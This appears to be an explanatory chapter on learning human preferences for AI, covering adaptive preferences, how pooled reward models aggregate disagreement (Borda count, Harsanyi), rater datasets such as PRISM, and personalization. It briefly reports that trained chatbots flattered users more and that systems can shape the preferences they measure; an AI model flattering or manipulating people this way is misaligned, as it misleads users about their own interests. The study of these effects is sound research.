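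In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns quotes Sen's observation that someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter may still be happy if she has learned to want little. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that some existing preferences, including some women's preferences about their own lives, are a bad basis for policy.

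It is unclear how common adaptation is. Robeyns describes a study by Tania Burchardt of British people born in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education chose to do so. But Robeyns also cites David Clark's conclusion that evidence from developing countries gives the adaptation argument only limited support.

#### Why more choices can't settle it

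Suppose Ana's nephew has a place at college but takes a job instead. He may never have wanted to go, or he may have lost interest after coming to believe that people like him don't get in. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which discusses young people who rejected higher education, distinguishes Elster's sour grapes from the self-denial that concerned Sen and Nussbaum. Either could explain the nephew's loss of interest.

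If college is now worth 2 points less to him than the job, both histories predict the same choices:

P(choices | never wanted it) = P(choices | gave it up).

The relative odds of the two histories stay the same however many times he turns down a place. The robot becomes surer that he prefers the job but learns nothing about why. He does prefer the job, and he knows the place is open to him, so the problem isn't a mistake about his options.

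The robot could look for other evidence, such as what he said about college when he was twelve, or whether students with similar interests and richer parents choose differently. The comparison would show an average effect, though, and not what happened to him. He could also try college for a term, but if he enjoyed it, he might have acquired a new preference instead of recovering an old one. Robeyns similarly argues that researchers can use class or gender to look for signs of adaptation in large surveys, but can't always remove its effects from the data.

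#### The case for adapting

Even a complete history would leave open whether the nephew's present preference should count. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, argues that giving up an unattainable wish is often wise, as the Stoics and Epicureans taught. People who keep wanting what they can't have are disappointed and spend effort they could use elsewhere. Nussbaum herself accepts that children are better off once they stop wishing they could fly. In Breakey's view, the fox went wrong by believing without evidence that the grapes were sour, and he could have stopped wanting them without that belief.

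Breakey also distinguishes adaptation from resignation, in which someone still has a wish but has learned to think it doesn't matter. A robot should account for this difference, because a resigned person may strongly want an option but never ask for it.

A bad origin doesn't always discredit a preference either. In Breakey's example, Amy's parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from her talent. She now loves the game, and stopping her from playing would harm her. According to Breakey, the philosopher Donald Bruckner has proposed that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection.

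Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, puts more weight on how the preference arose. He argues that adaptation undermines autonomy when its explanation has to stay hidden from the person. The fox couldn't go on calling the grapes sour if he knew he was doing so because they were out of reach. Someone who deliberately trains herself to want what she can get, however, knows why she wants it. Colburn also describes a case from Marilyn Friedman that raises a difficulty for tests based on reflection. A woman raised to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't feel disobedient. If she reflected, she might endorse obedience, and the test would accept a preference that her upbringing had instilled.

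Correcting for adaptation has dangers too. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns that stricter conditions on which desires count can encourage policies that override the desires people actually have. Outsiders also misdiagnose adaptation. Robeyns lists three errors identified by the philosopher Serene Khader: mistaking a lack of options for a state of mind, failing to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture, and overlooking a trade-off the person has made. The nephew, for example, may be taking the job because his family needs the money.

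Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that policy should aim to make people able to do things and leave them free not to. But Robeyns notes that someone with adapted preferences may not believe that an option is really open to her, and an observer will then mistake her refusal for a free choice. A robot helping the nephew could show him what college would cost and introduce him to students from similar families, but it shouldn't enrol him.

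### Systems that shape the preferences they measure

The robot can change what Ana wants. Suppose she likes bean stew and lentil stew equally, and each serving of a stew makes her like it 0.1 points more. The robot guesses that she prefers beans and serves bean stew 20 times. She now likes bean stew 2 points more than lentil stew, and with β = 1 she will choose it 88 percent of the time. If the robot had guessed lentils, she would now choose lentils 88 percent of the time, so her choices would match whichever guess the robot made.

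*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence from psychology and economics that people form many of their preferences through interaction, including by answering questions. After people choose between two options, they often like the chosen one more and the other less, especially if their initial preference was weak. A robot is therefore most likely to change one of Ana's preferences when she has barely formed it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) argues that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create, and that people's choices are therefore not always independent evidence of how much the system benefits them.

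A builder can measure this influence by having the robot vary the dinners at random and checking whether Ana's tastes follow what it serves. If the system has many users, the builder can also compare them with a group that receives no recommendations. These tests measure how much the system has changed people's preferences, but not whether the change was bad, since Ana may be glad that she learned to like lentils.

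Kanwal and Tran propose judging AI systems by how they change people's preferences over time. Among other things, people should endorse the changes on reflection, and the changes should rest on sound information and involve no manipulation. This makes the builder responsible for influence that a model of fixed preferences would leave out. But somebody still has to decide which influences are acceptable, and Friedman's example shows that reflection can itself be a product of influence.

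### When choices, statements and regret stop agreeing

In everyday life, different kinds of evidence about values usually agree. If Ana regrets a meal, she will probably avoid it in future and say that she didn't like it. Armstrong has argued that this agreement may not hold in unfamiliar conditions. He compares it to a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms, where air pressure and temperature rise and fall together. Once the town gets other kinds of weather, people can no longer infer one from the other. Advanced AI could change people's lives so much that the different kinds of evidence about their values also stop agreeing.

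Suppose a pill makes any food taste wonderful and removes all regret about eating. Ana says she doesn't want it, but if she took it once, she would choose it every day and never be sorry. Her choices and lack of regret would then be evidence that she wants the pill, while her earlier statement would be evidence that she doesn't.

Armstrong concludes that practical methods of inferring values aren't enough, because deciding between them requires a theory of what values are. One reply is that a robot can combine several methods, so that each makes up for the others' mistakes. This works if the methods fail independently, but the pill affects both choices and regret. Without a theory of values, the robot also can't tell which method has failed. Before Ana takes the pill, the robot can still notice that the methods are about to give conflicting results, and ask her while the pill can't yet affect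 her answer.

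## Applying what was learned from some people to others

Ana's nephew comes to stay for the summer, and the robot has almost no information about his tastes. Its maker has ratings from 500 other households and could use them to estimate what people in general like, guess what the nephew likes, or choose one dinner for everybody at the table. These uses have different requirements, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

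To estimate a population's preferences from a sample, the robot's maker needs a sample that resembles the population or a way to correct for the difference. Suppose 80 percent of the robot buyers who gave ratings are under 40, but only half the town is. Seventy percent of the younger buyers and 30 percent of the older ones like spicy food. The sample average is 62 percent, and weighting each age group by its share of the town lowers it to 50 percent. This correction works only if older people who bought a robot have the same tastes as older people who didn't. If buyers are more adventurous eaters than other people their age, weighting by age won't remove the error.

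The robot can use what it knows about a group to predict what one member wants only if the members are alike or it has some evidence about that person. If exactly 70 percent of younger people like spicy food, a robot that serves it to all of them will be wrong about 30 percent. A larger sample would make the 70 percent estimate more precise but wouldn't improve the guess about the nephew. A few of his own choices would help more, as they did with the mugs by the kettle.

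The robot needs a rule for turning many people's preferences into one decision. Even if it knew exactly how Ana, her nephew and her sister rank soup, curry and omelette, it would still have to choose what to cook when they disagree. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons at once has such a rule built in, and the developer may not know what it is.

### What a pooled reward model does with disagreement

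*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects feedback but is missing from the data a reward model learns from. A rater's identity is hidden context if the developer pools the comparisons without identifying who made them. The day of the week is hidden context if people answer differently on Mondays, and so are the instructions if some raters had to pick the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Raters' random mistakes also fit the definition.

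"Distributional Preference Learning" gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from rich families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes 80 percent of the students worse off by 1 point each and the rest better off by 20 points each. Students gain 3.2 points on average from the information, but four in five comparisons favour the answer without it, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

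With more than two answers, the outcome can be harder to predict. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of winning against each of the others. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank A over B over C, and 40 percent rank B over C over A. The model ranks B first, because B wins 70 percent of its comparisons on average and A wins 60 percent, even though most raters prefer A to B.

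| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of its rivals by 60 to 40, yet B ranks first because it has the highest average share of the votes. The Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these votes put B 0.31 points above A, and A 1.24 points above C. These scores predict that 58 percent of people prefer B to A, when in fact 60 percent prefer A to B. Training can magnify this error. If the language model produced A and B equally often before training and the penalty τ is 0.1, it produces B about 21 times as often as A afterward.

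One argument for choosing B is that everybody ranks it first or second, while 40 percent of people rank A last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers with a narrower majority behind them. Critics object that the Borda count rewards bland answers. It also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 percent who rank A first claimed to prefer C to B, the averages would be 60 percent for A, 40 for B and 50 for C, and A would win.

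#### When the result holds

The theorem assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons, picks the pairs uniformly at random and lets every answer have whatever score fits best. Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that the Borda ranking agrees with the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently and without unusual gaps. Passing moods might add variation of this kind, but family income doesn't, because it changes the value of advice about grants far more than that of advice about essays.

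If some answers appear in comparisons more often than others, the average gives them more weight. In the example, B does 40 points better than A against C, and 10 points worse than A against anything else, counting a comparison between identical answers as a tie. If C makes up a share w of the answers that the developer draws for comparison, B's lead over A is

0.4w − 0.1(1 − w) = 0.5w − 0.1.

B therefore wins only if C makes up more than a fifth of the answers. Language models often produce many versions of one answer, so C's share can be accidental. With three rewordings of A, three of B and a single C, the share is one seventh and A wins. Two more rewordings of C raise it to one third and B wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but the developer has to choose how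 to measure similarity.

Real reward models don't meet the condition that each answer's score can be set freely, because one network scores every answer and changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this dependence can lead to a worse result than the Borda count ever would. If the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, training can rank one answer below another even though every rater prefers the first.

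Some developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, to remove what they regard as noise. The reward model then ranks answers by how many of these majority contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. A wins both of its contests, so it comes first, whereas B would have ranked above A if the votes had not been replaced.

### Who gives the feedback

According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many of the judgements used in alignment come from very few people, some of whom work for the developer. HH-RLHF, a widely used collection from Anthropic, contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 people.

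PRISM, the data set in which Ghafouri and colleagues found people contradicting their own ratings, was meant to ask a wider range of people. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Each filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI system should behave. They then had up to six conversations with chatbots, two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it. The conversation continued with the model whose answer scored highest.

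An anonymous code links each rating to the rater's profile, so the rater's identity is no longer hidden context. The American and British samples, of 300 people each, roughly match the census on age, sex and ethnicity, but the rest of the sample is less balanced. All participants spoke English and worked through the same online platform, and they were more often white, Western and educated than the world's population.

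Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test how the choice of raters affects everyone else. They repeatedly drew a group of raters, found the model that the group rated highest, and calculated how well it suited the whole American sample. Small groups were more likely to pick a poor model, and groups of 100 men did worse than groups of 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Compared with representative groups, groups of 100 white people picked models that suited the whole sample slightly better on average but suited non-white people worse, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the white groups.

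No model suited most people. When the most popular one appeared alongside three others picked at random, Americans chose it 45 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. The ranking of models also changed with the region. For example, one model rose seven places among African participants. But rankings from samples of 100 people varied so much that some of these regional differences may be due to chance.

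#### Larger samples and more varied answers

Asking more people doesn't help if the answers they compare are all alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers selected to express different values, such as religious or secular advice on coping with a loss. People within each country differed widely. The English answers of 21 language models covered only the secular and individualistic part of this range, where 41 percent of people's scores lay. That figure may understate how well the models suit people, because the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose a standard model's answer.

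In 60 to 80 percent of cases, four answers from one model didn't include any that expressed traditional values, or any that emphasised security. A rater who wants such an answer can't reveal that preference by choosing among the four, just as Ana couldn't reveal a taste for okra. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by asking one model to write four answers that represent different values. Training on comparisons of these answers moved a model towards a chosen value, while training on PRISM's original answers barely did. A language model labelled which answers were preferred in this experiment, so the results show what a model can learn from the data but don't measure what people wanted.

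Community Alignment, a separate data set built with the same technique, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can directly measure disagreement about the same prompt.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) built comparisons for 20 countries without asking anyone to rate a chatbot. Language models invented about 500,000 comparisons from 2,000 people's answers to a long-running international survey of values. A simple program could tell which of five countries a person came from 89 percent of the time using the original survey answers, and 78 percent of the time using the invented comparisons, so much of the difference between countries survived. But the comparisons depend on the language models' guesses about, for example, which of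 two pieces of advice a person would prefer, given their survey answer about obedience in children. When 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting chatbots, they said which answers were more typical of their country's values, so their judgements don't show which answers they would want to read themselves.

#### Acceptable answers that lose

Comparisons can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers one at a time as acceptable or not. For example, someone may accept both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed, as the year of Malaysia's independence. For each of 107 questions, three people judged three answers. On 79 percent of the questions, at least two answers were each accepted by at least two of the three people, so a method that keeps only the winner would discard an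 answer with majority support.

The 79 percent figure alone is weak evidence about culture. Participants accepted 65 percent of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80 percent of the questions would have had two or more accepted answers. The evidence that people had coherent reasons is in their written explanations. Chua and colleagues also didn't train a reward model. Standard RLHF scores the runner-up instead of deleting it, so the loss they describe becomes serious only when the penalty τ is weak.

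### Why choices don't show who cares more

Suppose Ana chooses soup over curry 95 percent of the time and her nephew chooses curry over soup 60 percent of the time. With β = 1 for both, the formula gives soup a reward 2.9 points higher than curry for Ana and 0.4 points lower for her nephew. A robot that chooses the meal with the higher total reward will serve soup.

The robot can infer only β multiplied by the difference in reward from their choices. If Ana chooses very consistently, with a β of 3, and her nephew is careless or distracted, with a β of 0.1, then soup is worth only 1 point more to her, while curry is worth 4 points more to him, and the robot should serve curry. This explanation fits all their choices as well as one in which Ana cares more than her nephew. Star ratings don't solve the problem, because people also differ in how widely they spread their ratings.

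Pooled data can mislead even if everybody has the same β. Halpern and colleagues show that identical win rates can come from populations with very different average rewards. Take two towns with β = 1:

| Town | How people value A compared with B | Share choosing A | Average difference | Choose A twice out of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | Everyone values it 0.2 points more | 55% | +0.2 | 30% |
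| Southtown | Three quarters value it 1 point more, the rest 5 points less | 55% | −0.5 | 40% |

A developer who asks each person once can't tell the towns apart, but choosing A would help people on average in Northtown and harm them in Southtown. Asking each person twice reveals the difference, because Southtown's residents more often give the same answer both times. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole mix of preferences. They add that the time people take to answer may also indicate how strong their preferences are. Both methods still rely on assumptions about noise, and a slow answer is weak evidence about preference strength if the person reads slowly.

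#### What Harsanyi's theorem adds

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that makes the missing assumption clear. Suppose that each person's preferences between gambles follow the standard rules of expected utility, and that the group's preferences do too. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Then, apart from a constant, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

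W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

This seems to justify adding up reward functions, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Each person's utility has an arbitrary unit. Multiplying the nephew's utility by 4 and dividing his weight by 4 leaves W unchanged, so equal weights mean nothing until the units are fixed. If soup is worth 1 to Ana and 0 to her nephew, and curry is worth 0 to her and 1 to him, equal weights produce a tie. But if one of his units is four times as large a benefit as one of hers, curry should win. Neither person's choices, even between gambles, show how their units compare.

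A developer therefore has to add a judgement about how much different people gain or lose. One common choice is to set each person's best option to 1 and worst to 0, but then someone who slightly dislikes nuts counts as much as someone with a nut allergy. The developer could instead ask how much time or money each person would give up to get their preferred option, but would have to assume that an hour or a pound matters equally to everyone. Sen and the economist John Weymark also objected to Harsanyi that utilities derived from gambles may not measure welfare.

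### What developers can do about disagreement

#### Predicting a range of scores

A reward model can predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, each answer has a mean score μ and a spread σ, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread is a sign that people, or instructions, disagree about the answer. A second version spreads probability over a fixed list of possible scores.

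They tested both on HH-RLHF, in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The answers themselves could explain 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but 53 percent for the two combined. From this drop, a developer could tell that something was missing from the combined data. The researchers then gave the models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

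| Reward model, trained on the combined data | Scored the harmful reply higher | Identified the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, using a low estimate | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, using a low estimate | 13.4% | 66.2% |

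The low estimate is the score that an answer has only a 1 percent chance of falling below. The benefit came from this caution, since both new models did worse than the standard one when judged by their mean scores. Caution suits jailbreaks, where one side of the disagreement is about harm. It would not help the students who need the Pell Grant, because the lowest score for mentioning the grant is −1, from the richer students, and leaving it out scores 0. Someone has to look at the answers with a wide spread of scores and decide which disagreements call for caution.

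#### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to can train for the group that would do worst. The policy π then maximises

the smallest of [average reward of π for group g], over all groups g.

MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method that Chua and colleagues mention, takes this approach. Whether it helps the poorer students depends on where each group starts. If both groups start at 0, mentioning the grant leaves the richer students at −1, so the rule leaves it out. If the richer students start at 30, mentioning it gives the groups 29 and 20 points instead of 30 and 0, so the rule includes it. We can't infer these starting points from comparisons, because their scale has no natural zero. This objective therefore needs an even stronger assumption about how one person's rewards compare with another's than adding up rewards does.

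The rule also ignores the size of the groups, so it ranks an answer worth 1 point to everybody above one worth 10 points to 99 percent of people and 0.9 to the rest. The developer also has to choose the groups. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses PRISM data to build reward models for separate countries, including Chile, Israel and New Zealand. In a separate study of cultures, Agarwal and colleagues found that training on data from one country brought a model's answers closer to that country's profile, by up to 28 percent compared with other methods, but a model of the average person in a country can still be wrong about most people there.

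#### Learning a model for each person

A personal reward model avoids averaging over a group but has much less data to learn from. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personalization is worthwhile by inviting PRISM's participants back after two years. The 530 who returned each talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. All four started from Llama, Meta's family of open models. The first was unchanged, and the second was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third was trained on those ratings and also learned a short numerical code for each participant. The fourth received a written description of the participant.

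| Chatbot | Chosen after one reply | Rating out of 100, compared with the unchanged model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone, with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unchanged | 22.0% | – |
| Given a written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the pooled ratings. The personal code added about 1.5 points, and when people ranked the chatbots after a full conversation, its advantage over pooled training was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants would have paid 10 cents a week more for it. Using the written description gave worse results than using no description, largely because it made the replies shorter.

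This is the best evidence so far on personal models, because each model was judged by the person it was meant for. It doesn't show that personal differences are small, since half of PRISM's participants had supplied 19 comparisons or fewer, which is not much data for learning a person's tastes. Response length also explained more of the pooled model's advantage than of the personal model's. Outdated data seem a less likely explanation, since 92 percent of the participants still agreed with what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave.

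Both kinds of training had the drawback of making the chatbots flatter people more and act more like friends, which participants rewarded. A personal model could go further by learning which kind of flattery works on each person. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation may narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold.

#### Choosing a voting rule openly

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) argues that developers should use the theory of voting to decide how to combine feedback, instead of leaving it to the training formula. The theory shows why no rule is free of drawbacks. Suppose a third of raters rank answer A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever answer the developer picks, there is another that two thirds of the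 raters prefer.

A maximal lottery handles this by choosing an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative would win more than half of the comparisons against it. In the three-way cycle, each answer gets a probability of one third. In the earlier 60/40 example, A beats every other answer and gets all the probability, so 40 percent of people always receive the answer they rank last. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery by having it compete against versions of itself.

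Halpern and colleagues report a proof that supports this rule. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, everyone has the same β, and the developer sees one anonymous comparison per person. For large β, the best possible average reward can be up to about β/2 times what a maximal lottery achieves, and no other rule has a better guarantee. For a standard reward model without a penalty, the worst-case ratio is at least about β. The worst-case ratio grows with β because the choices of people who never make mistakes don't show how strongly they feel.

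The guarantee covers the worst case and doesn't show that users will like the result. A lottery may also give two people different answers to the same question, which is more acceptable when they ask for a poem than when they ask for the dose of a medicine. Near-copies of an answer can also affect the result, although exact copies don't.

### The case for one pooled model

Most people want an answer to be correct, clear and relevant, and a model trained on pooled data can learn these shared preferences. *PEBS* (2026) trained a reward model on 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 278 others. The model picked the answer they preferred 64 percent of the time, without any information about them. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test built around individual users' needs, reward models reached 70 to 75 percent accuracy without seeing the users' profiles, because many of those needs,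 such as practical advice, are common to nearly everyone.

Predictions tailored to one person can also be little or no more accurate than predictions tailored to someone else. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) had language models imitate individual raters after seeing examples of their judgements. With one example, imitations of a rater predicted that rater's harmlessness judgements no better than imitations of other raters did. With eight examples, they were right 50 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for imitations of other raters. The majority view of three raters matched the individual's judgement about 80 percent of the time, but this figure is inflated because the individual was one of the three.

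A pooled model is therefore a good starting point for someone new, and the robot can move away from it as evidence arrives. Statisticians call this shrinkage. A simple version is

estimate = [n / (n + k)] × personal average + [k / (n + k)] × pooled average,

where n is the number of the person's own ratings and k is larger when people are more alike or their ratings noisier. Suppose the average customer gives curry 3 stars and k is 10. If the nephew gives 5 stars to each of his first five curries, the robot's estimate for him is 3.7. After 40 such curries it is 4.6. *PEBS* applies shrinkage to the scores of a pooled reward model, rater by rater.

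The case for applying what was learned from some people to others is weakest when people disagree for lasting reasons and a wrong answer harms some of them much more than others. For example, a model trained on pooled data may correctly predict that people prefer clear answers, but still leave out the Pell Grant when explaining how to pay for college, an omission that matters most to low-income students.

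### Testing on people the model hasn't met

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out of training. If the same raters made the training and test comparisons, the model may do well because it has learned those raters' habits. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), for example, uses different texts for training and testing but lets some raters appear in both sets. This is a fair test of how well a model predicts the same raters' views on new texts. But most of a product's users rated nothing in the training data, so its developer should hold out all the ratings from some people. *PEBS* and *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* both split the PRISM dataset this way.

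The people a developer leaves out of training should match the intended use. To find out whether a model will work in Kenya, the developer can train it without data from Kenyans and then test it on Kenyans. To find out whether a personal model is worth having, the developer can give it a new person's ratings a few at a time and see how soon its predictions beat the pooled model's. Testing whether a reward function still works when the surroundings change is separate, and requires observing the same person in a new setting, such as a different town.

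Simulated people are not yet a substitute for real ones. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each PRISM-X participant and rank the same conversations, it picked the person's favourite chatbot 40 percent of the time. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 percent of the time, which is a more useful standard than 100 percent because people are not perfectly consistent. The simulation also ranked the pooled chatbot above the personal one, the reverse of the human participants' ranking.

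The developer should then report the errors for each group. Suppose a model is right 85 percent of the time for four fifths of users and 50 percent of the time for the rest. Its overall accuracy is 78 percent, but it does no better than chance for one user in five. Accuracy estimates are less reliable for small groups. An estimate based on 50 comparisons can easily be off by 14 percentage points, and by more if only a few people made the comparisons. The developer also has to explain how the groups are defined. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that one reward model was right on 55 percent of questions about Italians and 33 percent of those about East Asians, but these groups are the people mentioned in the questions, not the people who rated the answers.

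To judge a rule for combining preferences, the developer can calculate how each group would fare under several rules, as PRISM did for different groups of raters. Accuracy alone won't show whether the rule is good. The robot's maker could leave whole households out of training, predict what each person in them would like, and compare the errors for owners with those for children and guests. The comparison would include guests such as the nephew, who rarely rate the dinners.
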